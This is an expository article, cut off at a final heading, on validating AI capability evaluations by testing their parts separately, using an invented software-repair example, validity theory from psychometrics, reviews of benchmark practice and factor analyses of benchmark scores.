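# Validating AI capability evaluations by testing their parts separately

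## Composite evaluations and what it means to validate one part

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that developers and researchers use to compare models. A benchmark for a language model may be just a few hundred exam questions, each with one right answer. Tests of agents are more elaborate. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running a command, reading the result and choosing what to do next. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, treats agent tests separately in its guidance for evaluators because they raise further questions about the agent's reliability, the software around the model and the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent works.

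The software around the model is called a harness or scaffold. It gives the model tools, manages its input and turns its output into actions. The grader is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an output is correct. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) points out that testing an agent always tests the model and harness together. The guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from the actual outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader has to check the database for a reservation.

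A composite evaluation combines the results of several tests, stages or judgements by a stated rule. A part is any piece that the evaluator scores or checks separately. Anthropic gives the example of a coding agent that must fix a security hole that lets users log in with an empty password. One grader runs tests on the repaired program, another rates the quality of the code, and others scan the code for errors, check the security log for a blocked login, and check that the agent read the relevant files and ran the tests. The evaluator may require a minimum weighted total or require the work to pass every grader. Work that fails one grader can still succeed under the first rule, but not under the second.

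Evaluators have practical reasons for testing parts separately. The full task may take many hours of computing and need a human expert to grade it, while a program can score a narrow part in seconds. The full test can also be too dangerous. Evaluators can't let a volunteer attack a power grid to see whether a model's advice works, but they can safely ask the model to find a flaw in a copy of the control software. Separate tests also help to diagnose failures. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook by Truong and Koyejo last updated in June 2026, observes that evaluators can learn very little from a system's average accuracy about why it succeeds or where it fails. Even a score of zero can mislead. When a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, Anthropic advises evaluators to suspect the task before the agent, and cites an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench. The audit showed that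 a task could ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests looked for the script in one particular place.

Whether testing the parts separately is useful depends on what each part measures, what an evaluator can conclude from its result, and when they can combine the results to judge the whole.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to know whether an agent can maintain its software. The evaluators collect 100 faulty programs and use them to test the agent on three steps separately.

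| Step | What the agent receives | What the grader checks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | The program and a user's complaint | Whether the agent names the faulty lines | 90% |
| Write a repair | The program and the correct location of the fault | Whether the repaired program passes a set of hidden tests | 80% |
| Confirm the repair | A program with a finished repair, sound or unsound | Whether the agent accepts a sound repair and rejects an unsound one | 90% |

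In an end-to-end test, the agent would receive only the program and the complaint. It would have to write a repair based on its own diagnosis and then confirm that repair.

### Validity belongs to the claim

A score of 80% may suggest that the agent is good at repairing software. Whether the score supports that conclusion is a question of validity, which specialists in psychological and educational testing studied long before language models existed. They traditionally divided validity into three kinds. Content validity is how well the tasks in a test cover the subject of the claim. Criterion validity is how closely the scores agree with an outside measure, such as later job performance. Construct validity is how well the scores reflect an underlying ability, such as reasoning, that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from the scores.

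In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick called this division fragmented and incomplete, partly because it left out the consequences of acting on a score. He treated all three as evidence about one thing, what the score means, and held that validity belongs to that meaning and to the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had made the point more bluntly forty years earlier: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

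Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turned this view into a method. The evaluator lays out the argument from the test answers to the final claim, including every inference and assumption, and then judges how plausible each one is. Kane holds that more ambitious claims are usually more useful but need more support. He adds that evidence for an interpretation does not automatically justify a use. For example, the company might have excellent evidence that its agent repairs faults at a known location, but no grounds for letting the agent change live software at night.

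Truong and Koyejo disagree that validity is a property only of interpretations. Under their stricter standard, the ability being tested must exist and must cause the answers on the test. They also accept that quite different underlying structures can produce the same scores, so evaluators cannot establish validity from the scores alone and need several kinds of evidence. In practice, evaluators would do much the same work under Messick's view.

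Messick described two ways in which an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. A test may be too narrow for the claim, which he called construct underrepresentation. The repair test in the example underrepresents software maintenance because it leaves out the search for the fault. Scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the claim. A capable agent can score too low if the grader rejects every repair that is not in one file format, and a model can score too high if its training data included the faults and their published repairs.

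What counts as foreign to an evaluation depends on how broad its claim is, which complicates any attempt to split the evaluation into parts. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. An examiner may want to keep this skill out of a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, in the software example, an evaluator who wants to know only whether the agent can locate faults may fairly ignore a rambling explanation. But if the claim is about maintenance, the quality of the explanation matters, because the agent has to write its repair from it.

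### Limited and inflated conclusions

A limited conclusion covers only the tasks, system and conditions that the evaluators tested. They may conclude from the repair test that this agent, in this harness, repaired 80 of these 100 faults when it was told where each one was. Saying that the agent repairs four in five faults is a broader claim, because it leaves out that the agent was given the locations and it includes faults outside the sample. Saying that the agent can maintain the company's software is broader still, because the repair test did not measure the other abilities that maintenance requires.

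*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure for judging such steps. Its opening example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. From its score, one could infer that the system will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The second claim needs far more support. The evaluator first identifies whether the claim is about something directly measurable (a criterion, such as accuracy on the textbook's questions) or something abstract (a construct, such as mathematical reasoning). The evaluator then establishes whether the test measured that same thing. If it measured something else, the evaluator establishes whether the score predicts the object of the claim directly or only through an ability assumed to underlie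 both.

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim, as Salaudeen and colleagues show with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the claim is that a system can answer questions of this type, the main concerns are whether GPQA covers the three subjects fairly and whether the result holds in other settings. If the claim is that the system can answer scientific questions in general, the evaluator must also show that GPQA scores predict results on other examinations. A claim about general reasoning requires all of this, plus evidence that the score reflects reasoning rather than specialist knowledge or memory. Salaudeen and colleagues found neither of these additional kinds of evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA.

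Even generalizing from a benchmark's questions to others of the same kind takes some statistical work. In a 2026 report, AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy across the wider set of similar questions, and its uncertainty.

The procedure in *Measurement to Meaning* identifies the kind of evidence a claim needs but not how much is enough, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of the GPQA claims as subjective. They also concede that any inference through an assumed ability requires an account of how the abilities of AI systems relate to one another and to test results, which researchers do not yet have. For now, this favours narrow claims. A test that is poor evidence of reasoning may be good evidence of something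 narrower, and they object to discarding its results merely because they don't support the broader claim. The same argument is the best case for testing an evaluation's parts separately, although combining narrow claims from several studies into a claim about real use requires its own evidence.

### Dependence and interaction

Even if the conclusions about finding, repairing and confirming are all sound, they do not by themselves establish a conclusion about maintenance, for two reasons. The first two steps of the invented example are enough to show both.

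Dependence means that success on one part carries information about success on another. The agent finds 90 of the 100 faults, and it repairs 80 of them when it knows where they are. If the 10 faults that it cannot find are all among the 20 that it cannot repair, both steps succeed on 80 faults. If those 10 are all faults that it could have repaired, both steps succeed on only 70. If finding a fault has no bearing on repairing it, the expected number is 72. The separate scores are 90% and 80% in every case, so the scores alone cannot tell the evaluators which case they have. Their records can, provided that they used the same faults in both tests and kept the results fault by fault. They need only count the overlap, without running the agent again. (Whether finding and repairing are different abilities at all is a further statistical question.)

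Interaction means that the success rate of one part changes with the state of another. The repair test gave the agent the correct location, clearly stated, but in real work the agent starts from its own diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis will usually ruin the repair, and the counts above already allow for this because they include only faults on which both steps succeed. But a diagnosis can identify the right lines and satisfy the grader while still being a poor starting point for repair, perhaps because it misstates the cause or also lists several functions that are not at fault. Suppose the agent, working from its own correct diagnoses, repairs 54 of the 90 faults it has found. Its success rate at repair has dropped from 80% to 60%. Overlap between the two separate tests cannot explain a count of 54, because the lowest count it allowed was 70.

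A small shortfall would be weaker evidence than this, because an agent's results vary between runs. Interaction between the parts can also help the agent. An agent that has searched a program for a fault may understand the program better than one that was given a line number, and may then write better repairs than the separate test predicted. Whether the interaction helps or hurts, evaluators cannot detect its effect from records of the separate tests, however detailed, so they have to let the agent attempt a repair from its own diagnosis.

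### How benchmark builders define and justify their tests

Evaluators can work through these problems only if they have said what they are measuring, and many have not. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language model benchmarks from six leading research conferences up to 2024 in *Measuring what Matters*. They filtered 46,114 papers by keyword and with the help of a language model, then had 29 experts read the rest, which left 445 papers that each presented a new or substantially changed benchmark.

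Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted one. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

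The percentages are approximate. When a second expert coded a sample of 46 papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review. Practice still seemed unsettled the following year. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

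Most benchmarks in the review (61.2%) define what they measure as a combination of several abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such abilities separately, though they allow that a combined score is useful where no single measure is adequate. They apply this advice to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its creators attributed the problems' difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and they gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not count against it. Bean and colleagues suggest building that precaution into the benchmark by letting a model answer with an expression that the grader then evaluates. They also suggest annotating every problem with how much reading comprehension and logical reasoning it requires.

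## How an evaluation is divided into parts

The three tests in the software example follow the order of the work, in which the agent finds a fault, repairs it and confirms the repair. The evaluators could also have divided the evaluation by subject, with one score for database faults and another for display faults. They could have checked each piece of their test equipment separately, or examined each inference between the score and the claim about maintenance. These divisions suit different purposes, and one evaluation can combine several.

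### By ability or subject

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), a public ranking of language models, tests five abilities, each with one existing benchmark. It uses MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, GPQA for reasoning, IFEval for following instructions, WildBench for dialogue and Omni-MATH for mathematical reasoning. A model's overall score is the mean of its five benchmark scores.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) divides one such result into its parts. The system it describes collects published scores from many sources in a common format. The HELM record for a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o contains the five benchmark scores and their mean, 0.634. The system stores each benchmark score separately, so a reader can compare GPT-4o's 0.713 on MMLU-Pro with MMLU-Pro results that other testers obtained in different harnesses. It labels the mean a summary and excludes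 it from averages across the whole collection so that the five results aren't counted twice.

Separating the scores shows that the mean combines different kinds of measurement. The MMLU-Pro and GPQA scores are shares of correct answers, while a language model judges the answers to Omni-MATH, and WildBench uses its own scoring scale. Each benchmark counts for a fifth of the mean regardless of its size, so one of GPQA's 448 questions affects the mean more than twice as much as one of the 1,000 questions taken from MMLU-Pro.

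A benchmark's label is weak evidence of what it measures. HELM lists GPQA under reasoning, but GPQA's questions also require specialist knowledge of science. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) labels individual questions instead. The ADeLe Team, who published the method in *Nature* in 2026, wrote rubrics for 18 abilities or demands, including attention, comprehension, reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. The team rates how much of each a question requires, then plots how often a model succeeds at each level. The plots form a profile of the model, which the team can compare with the demands of a new task. The question set in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* contains 16,108 rated questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and the team has profiled 15 models.

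The team also used the ratings to check 14 benchmarks against their creators' claims. For each benchmark, they listed the abilities its creators claimed it measured and the abilities the ratings showed it measured, then calculated what share of all the listed abilities appeared on both lists. The highest share was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench. The share was 33% for Omni-MATH, 17% for MMLU-Pro and zero for nine of the 14. These figures depend on the team's own rubrics, but they are a good reason to check whether a part measures the ability it is named after.

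ADeLe predicts fairly well which questions a model will answer correctly. The team measured its predictions by AUROC, roughly the chance that a question the model answered correctly had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. Across the 15 models, AUROC ranged from 0.775 to 0.882 for new questions from tasks already in the data, and from 0.732 to 0.851 for entirely new tasks. The team first released this work in March 2025 and acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since. But good predictions do not establish that the 18 abilities are distinct. The team says it matters little which list researchers start with, provided that they then fit predictive models and select the dimensions that help.

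Dividing an evaluation by ability also leaves out the order of the work. An agent might score well on both comprehension and programming but write its diagnosis too poorly to use in the next step.

### By stage of a task

Replicating a study in social science means testing its claim again on new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage et al., 2026) divides this work into three stages, using 39 studies that human researchers had already tried to replicate. In the extraction stage, an AI agent records the key details of the original paper and searches the web for new data. In the generation stage, it plans the analysis and runs it. In the interpretation stage, it compares the results with criteria fixed in advance and decides whether the claim held up. For most of the benchmark's 3,128 checkpoints, a language model compares the agent's work with a human reference.

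Nguyen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025. The last column below gives the percentage of studies on which the agent reached the same conclusion as the human researchers.

| Model | Recording details | Finding all the data | Planning | Running the analysis | Interpreting | Right conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.7 | 15.8 | 79.4 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 76.9 |
| o3 | 61.0 | 15.8 | 83.8 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 66.7 |
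| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 10.5 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.9 | 15.8 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 87.0 | 48.7 |

GPT-5 and o3 ran analyses well but found all the required data for only three of the 19 studies in the search test. A single score for the final conclusion would not have shown this weakness in searching, especially since the agents received the data before the analysis whether or not they had found it.

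Stage scores can mislead when an agent divides a task differently from the evaluators. GPT-5 scored lower than o3 on planning, but Nguyen and colleagues found from the records that GPT-5 tended to postpone inspecting the data and translating code until it ran the analysis. They regard this as a different way of dividing the task rather than a real failure.

The stage scores also don't reliably predict the conclusion. o3 scored higher than GPT-5 on interpretation but got 26 conclusions right, compared with 30 for GPT-5. GPT-5-mini averaged 87 on interpretation but reached the right conclusion on only 19 of the 39 studies, one fewer than if it had always answered that the claim held up. The interpretation score averages 13 items in the agent's report, so an agent can do well on most of them and still get the most important one wrong. With only 39 studies, though, a gap of four conclusions between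 two models may be due to chance.

### By piece of the measuring apparatus

Apart from the model, a score depends on the tasks, the harness, the grader and, in conversational tests, the simulated user (a program that plays a person). Evaluators can check each of these without measuring how capable the agent is. In the software example, they might give the grader twenty correct repairs written in different styles and count how many it rejects. They might also pass a known repair through the harness to check that it reaches the grader intact.

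*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) reviews systems and benchmarks for answering questions from tables of data, and describes flaws that testing the parts separately could catch. Two benchmarks use a language model as the simulated user and show it the code for the desired analysis. The model is told to draw on the code in conversation without sharing it, but Gomm and colleagues warn that it may leak information that the tested system never asked for. Evaluators could look for leaks by putting a fixed list of questions to the simulated user with no agent present. Graders also need checking, since Gomm and colleagues cite a comparison in which language models and human experts agreed on only 67% of judgements about more complex analyses.

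Such checks prevent evaluators from attributing the effects of their own equipment to the agent. They do not locate the agent's weaknesses, and a harness and grader that work correctly when tested separately may still distort the score when used together. The checks also depend on a record of how the test was set up, which published results rarely include. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test.

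### By step in the argument

Another way to divide an evaluation is Kane's method, which lays out every inference between the test answers and the final claim. To draw a claim about the company's software from the repair score, the evaluators have to assume that a repair which passes the hidden tests is sound. They also assume that the success rate would hold for other faults of the same kind, that the 100 faults resemble those in users' complaints, and that the agent would do as well when working from its own diagnosis.

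Each assumption needs its own evidence. Engineers can read a sample of the repairs that passed, a statistician can estimate the uncertainty of the success rate, and the evaluators can compare the 100 faults with the company's complaint log. The assumption about the agent's own diagnosis requires another experiment. Separating the assumptions stops the evaluators from collecting evidence for one when the doubt is about another. For example, if the 100 faults are much simpler than the ones users report, running the agent on them again will not show whether it can repair the harder ones.

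Even the first step in the argument, identifying the score, is often imprecise. Reuel and colleagues trace every score through five levels: a family of related benchmarks, any composite that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, a subset of its questions and the metric. Their example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. That score is the accuracy on an advanced subset of MATH-500, one version of MATH, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Three organizations published GPT-5 scores for the full MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

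A chain of inferences does not show where the agent fails, and evaluators can easily overlook an assumption they share. Division by argument therefore works best alongside tests of the agent's stages or abilities.

### A procedure for dividing an evaluation

The software evaluators start by writing down the final claim, because it determines which parts they need. The claim might be that the agent, in its present harness, can turn a user's complaint about the company's software into a sound repair without help from an engineer. A claim about an assistant that works beside an engineer would need different parts.

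The evaluators then list what the agent must do for the claim to be true, and note whether each part is necessary or replaceable. Finding the fault is necessary because the claim rules out help. If the company always has an engineer review repairs before release, the agent's own confirmation is replaceable, and a poor score on it weakens the claim less. The evaluators also note whether the agent needs all the parts, any one of them, or one route that it must choose in advance, because this determines how they will later combine the results. Drawing up the list may reveal parts that nobody has tested. For example, some complaints are too vague for the agent to act on until it asks the user a question.

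Next they write tasks for each part, using the same 100 faults throughout so they can count the overlap. They set what the agent receives in each test and decide in advance what evidence would convince them that the test is sound.

| Part | Needed for the claim? | What the agent receives | Evidence that the test is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | Yes | The program and the complaint | Engineers working independently mark the same lines as the answer key |
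| Write a repair | Yes | The correct location in one run, its own diagnosis in another | The hidden tests accept several different sound repairs and reject known bad ones |
| Confirm the repair | No, if an engineer reviews it | Sound and unsound repairs, including some of its own | The unsound repairs resemble mistakes that the agent really makes |

Finally, the evaluators hold back one end-to-end test. They might set aside 50 further faults that nobody uses to write the part tests or adjust the harness. Before running the agent on these faults, they use its results on the part tests to predict how many it will repair, and they write the prediction down. If the agent repairs far fewer, they may have missed a part, or the parts may affect one another. If they saw the end-to-end result first, they could adjust the list of parts to fit it, and the test would no longer check the division.

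### Supplied and self-produced inputs

Of these decisions, the choice of input most affects what a score means. If evaluators supply a correct intermediate result, such as the location of a fault, the score measures how well the agent performs one part when everything before it has gone right, and leaves out the errors the agent would carry over from earlier parts in real use. If the agent works from its own result instead, the score includes those errors, and the agent may fail at repair because it misdiagnosed the fault.

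Running the agent on the same faults with and without the correct locations lets the evaluators separate failures to find a fault from failures to diagnose it. Suppose that the agent repairs 80 of the 100 faults when given the correct locations, that it can find 72 of those 80 by itself, and that it repairs 54 when working from its own diagnoses. The drop from 80 to 72 comes from faults that it could repair but could not find. In the drop from 72 to 54, it found the right lines, so the likely cause is the content of its diagnoses. The company might address the first loss with a better search tool and the second by requiring a clearer written diagnosis, but the evaluators should first repeat the runs to check that the differences are not due to chance.

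The confirmation test also needs unsound repairs as inputs, and evaluators could create these by planting errors in good code. But the agent may spot a planted error more easily than one of its own, because the misunderstanding that led it to write a bad repair can also lead it to approve the repair. The safest test therefore includes both planted errors and the agent's own. Evaluators can save the agent's diagnoses and repairs and reuse them as fixed inputs to repeat a later part many times from the same starting point. They have to collect new ones when the model or harness changes, since the old mistakes may no longer be typical.

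ReplicatorBench uses both kinds of input. Nguyen and colleagues supply prepared data before the analysis begins so that search errors do not affect later stages. GPT-5's score of 95 for running analyses is therefore for work on data that it would often have failed to find. The interpretation stage instead starts from the agent's own output. The supplied data separate searching from analysing, although Nguyen and colleagues call the benchmark end-to-end.

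The results show how errors pass from one part of an evaluation to the next when the evaluators don't separate them. Many of the original analyses were written in R or other languages, and in one setting the agents had to translate them into Python. Translation led to fewer crashes and often improved the scores for running the analysis. But mistranslated code sometimes ran without crashing and produced wrong numbers, which the agents then interpreted.

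Supplying an intermediate result can also change what the agent does. In another comparison, GPT-5 received either the data and the human researchers' code or the data alone. Without the code, it produced better plans, apparently because it had to spend more time exploring the data, but its interpretations and final conclusions were worse. An evaluator who measured planning only with the code supplied would have underestimated how well GPT-5 plans without it.

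Evaluators often give the system more help than they intend. Of the 23 table benchmarks that Gomm and colleagues compare in detail, nine provide exactly the tables the system needs, and only six make it search an open collection. The others limit the search to a small set, usually a single database. Even when the system has to search, a question may reveal where to look by naming a file or column that a real user would not know. Gomm and colleagues used a language model to check for such details. It flagged 70% of the questions in InfiAgent-DABench, 78% in DABstep and 85% in TOPBench, which are all data analysis benchmarks, but none in NQ-Tables, whose questions are answered from Wikipedia tables.

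### How finely to divide

Evaluators can divide almost any part into smaller parts. For example, finding a fault involves reading the complaint, searching the files, reproducing the failure and identifying its cause. If the agent doesn't find the fault, a score for each step would help evaluators identify where it went wrong.

Table analysis shows the benefit of finer checks. Most of the benchmarks in the review by Gomm and colleagues grade only the final answer, so a system can get full marks for reaching the right number by a faulty method, and no marks for an analysis that is sound except for its last step. InfiAgent-DABench breaks the answer into several values and checks each one. A few others check components of the analysis itself. KramaBench, for instance, checks for key functions that a correct analysis must contain, and BLADE checks whether the system chose appropriate variables.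 Component checks can give partial credit and show where the analysis went wrong. Some can also accept different valid methods, whereas comparing the program with a single reference solution penalizes any unusual approach.

Someone has to write the components for each task and verify that the list is correct and complete, which takes more work as tasks become more complex. Gomm and colleagues report that this work has so far kept such benchmarks small. Automating the division can introduce errors. For example, BLADE uses a language model to convert a system's code into separate operations before comparing them with a reference, and if the conversion is wrong, the system may lose marks for something it did correctly.

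Dividing an evaluation into more parts also leaves less evidence for each part's result. ADeLe has thousands of questions, but some combinations of ability and demand level contain only one. Drawing conclusions about every part requires enough tasks for each, which can make a detailed division more expensive than a larger end-to-end test.

The number of parts also changes what an overall pass means. Evaluations usually average their component checks, but CausalReasoningBenchmark, which tests whether systems can estimate cause and effect from data, gives credit only when an analysis meets every requirement. Under such a rule, each added check is another chance to fail, including by grader error. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of sound work, and these errors are independent, three checks reject about 6% of it and 30 checks reject about 45%. An agent that passes three broad parts but fails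 one of 30 narrow ones has therefore not necessarily become less capable.

Averaging avoids this strictness but gives more weight to the parts that evaluators split into the most checkpoints. Planning accounts for 1,170 of ReplicatorBench's 3,128 checkpoints, or 37%, and the final conclusions account for 39, or about 1%. In a simple average over all checkpoints, an agent could make up for many wrong conclusions with slightly better plans. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the stages and the conclusions separately.

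Evaluators can reasonably stop dividing an evaluation when a further division would not change what they do or conclude. A single score for finding faults is enough if the company would respond to a missed fault in the same way whether the agent misread the complaint or searched the wrong files. Separate tests are worth the extra work if the company could fix the first problem by redesigning the complaint form and the second by improving the search tool.

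## Whether the parts measure different abilities

Finding a fault and repairing it are different steps, but they may depend on the same ability. If the agents best at finding faults are always best at repairing them, a company that only wants to rank agents gains little from running both tests.

Evaluators need results from many agents to tell whether finding faults and repairing them are different abilities. One agent's fault-by-fault records show how often it succeeds at both steps. Correlation across agents shows whether agents that do better on one step also tend to do better on the other. Strong agents may beat weak ones at both steps even if, within each agent, missing a fault is unrelated to being unable to repair it.

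### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Suppose evaluators write two tests of finding faults, one based on users' complaints and one on error logs, and two tests of repairing them. They run 40 agents on all four. If the two finding tests measure the same ability, agents that score high on one should score high on the other. Testers call this convergent evidence. If finding and repair are separate abilities, the finding tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with the repair tests, which is discriminant evidence. Correlations of 0.85 within each pair and 0.50 between the pairs would support the view that finding and repair are separate abilities. If all the correlations were 0.85, the scores would provide no evidence for separating them.

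*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the same reasoning to two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and FrontierMath. If MATH scores predict FrontierMath scores no better than they predict scores on a geography quiz, the scores are evidence of a general skill at benchmarks but not of a separate mathematical ability. Tests can also correlate for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a shared answer format, harness or grader.

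### How factor analysis works

Four tests have only six correlations between them, but 44 tests have 946. Factor analysis summarizes such a set. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, and assumes that a few hidden quantities, called factors, produce the correlations. In matrix notation, the model is

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of one model's test scores, and *f* is the list of its levels on the factors. *L* is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The last term, *e*, is the part of each score specific to that test, including chance and quirks such as a confusing instruction.

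When a single factor is fitted to standardized scores, a test's loading is its correlation with that factor. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variance (the variation in its scores between models) that the factor explains. The product of two tests' loadings is the correlation the factor predicts between them. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the factor explains 81% and 64% of their variance and predicts a correlation of 0.72. If their actual correlation is 0.85, the tests share something that the factor does not cover.

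Analysts often decide how many factors to keep by parallel analysis, which generates random tables of the same size as the data and keeps only factors larger than those in the random tables. In an exploratory analysis, the data determine all the loadings. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which tests depend on which factor, then checks how well that structure fits. In both kinds, researchers name the factors afterwards, usually by looking at the tests with the highest loadings.

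### One factor or several

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks covering science, mathematics, programming, long documents and agent tasks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The factor therefore explains 89% of the variance in GPQA scores but only 59% in those for Humanity's Last Exam. The remaining 41% could come from a separate ability, measurement error or both.

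The result also depends on which tests went into the table. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests from neuropsychology and gave them to ten models. The models' average score on these tests correlated strongly (0.86) with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. But one version of the tests, a set of picture puzzles in which the model must complete a pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the same benchmarks. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL solved about 49% of the puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 28%. The low correlation may be partly noise, because there were only ten models and three of them did no better than guessing among the eight options. Still, a table with many such puzzles might well have produced a second factor.

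*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organization Epoch AI, uses a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. This sum, called the first component, accounts for about half the variance, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. The second component is only borderline significant. Models rank high on it if they do well on agent tasks relative to vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

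Epoch's figure of one half is not directly comparable with the 75% from Haznitrama and colleagues, because the two analyses used different benchmarks and methods. Epoch also filled each gap in its table using scores from the five most similar models, which can make the data look more orderly than they are.

A strong general factor can also fit the data badly. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, fitted one factor to the scores of 3,792 models on six benchmarks, taken from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. The loadings were high, from 0.65 to nearly 1. But the RMSEA, which measures the mismatch between actual and predicted relationships among the tests, was 0.304, and Federiakin counts 0.08 or above as poor. However, the typical gap between an actual and a predicted correlation was about 0.05, which he considers acceptable.

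The largest gaps had plausible explanations. The loadings of MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) implied a correlation of about 0.68, but the estimate rose to about 0.78 when Federiakin let them share something beyond the general factor. He attributes the difference to the mathematics and science questions in MMLU. HellaSwag (common sense) and TruthfulQA (whether models repeat popular misconceptions) had a lower correlation than the factor predicted, about 0.46 instead of 0.61.

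A one-factor model fitted the leaderboard's second version better, with an RMSEA of 0.134 on the raw scores and 0.092 after a correction for guessing. Federiakin concludes that both versions have a general factor, along with smaller links between tests with similar content.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors often separated tasks that look alike. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tasks, but GPQA fell under the factor for graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA under the one for understanding long documents.

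Some of the disagreement over the number of factors comes from the analysts' choices. Maimon and colleagues kept enough factors to explain 85% of the variance and required the factors to be uncorrelated. Analysts can also rotate the loadings, which re-expresses them on different axes without changing how well they fit the data. One rotation may show a large general factor and several small ones, while another spreads the general factor across eight skills. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

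### Accounting for model size and measurement error

Larger models tend to do better on almost every test, so a general factor may partly reflect size. Kearns examined this with 4,395 models from the second version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, using their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles. When he subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounted for some of the shared variation, but much of it remained.

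His structured capabilities model combines two earlier approaches. Factor models give every test its own error term but ignore size. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, relate abilities to the scale of a model but extract those abilities by principal component analysis. Because that method has no separate error term for each test, the effects of one benchmark's odd formatting can end up in the estimates of ability. Kearns's model works in two steps:

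capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

adjusted score = sum of (loading × capability) + error specific to the test

The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in capability. The adjustment corrects for guessing and replaces a straight line with an S-shaped curve, so that scores change slowly near the guessing rate and near 100%. Apart from two constants for each subtask, the adjusted score is the logarithm of (score − guessing rate) / (1 − score). On questions with two options, a score of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, so it becomes log(0.25/0.25), or zero.

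Kearns compared this structured model with a standard factor model, in which one dominant factor explained 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mainly a proxy for size. But he also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size, and its three largest factors explained almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). Replacing the straight line with a curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, so the comparison does not show that general ability is just size.

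The fit comparison was also mixed. Adding size improved the two measures that balance accuracy against complexity but slightly worsened the measures of how closely the model reproduced the data.

Kearns then tested prediction by leaving out one subtask at a time, estimating the models' capabilities from the other 18, and using the results of the lowest-scoring 80% of models on the omitted subtask to predict those of the top 20%. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the observational scaling law and 3.56 for size alone. It beat the scaling law on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of that difference came from a single subtask. The data cover only open models on a leaderboard that closed in March 2025, and BIG-Bench Hard does not test agents.

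### Whether a separate score adds information

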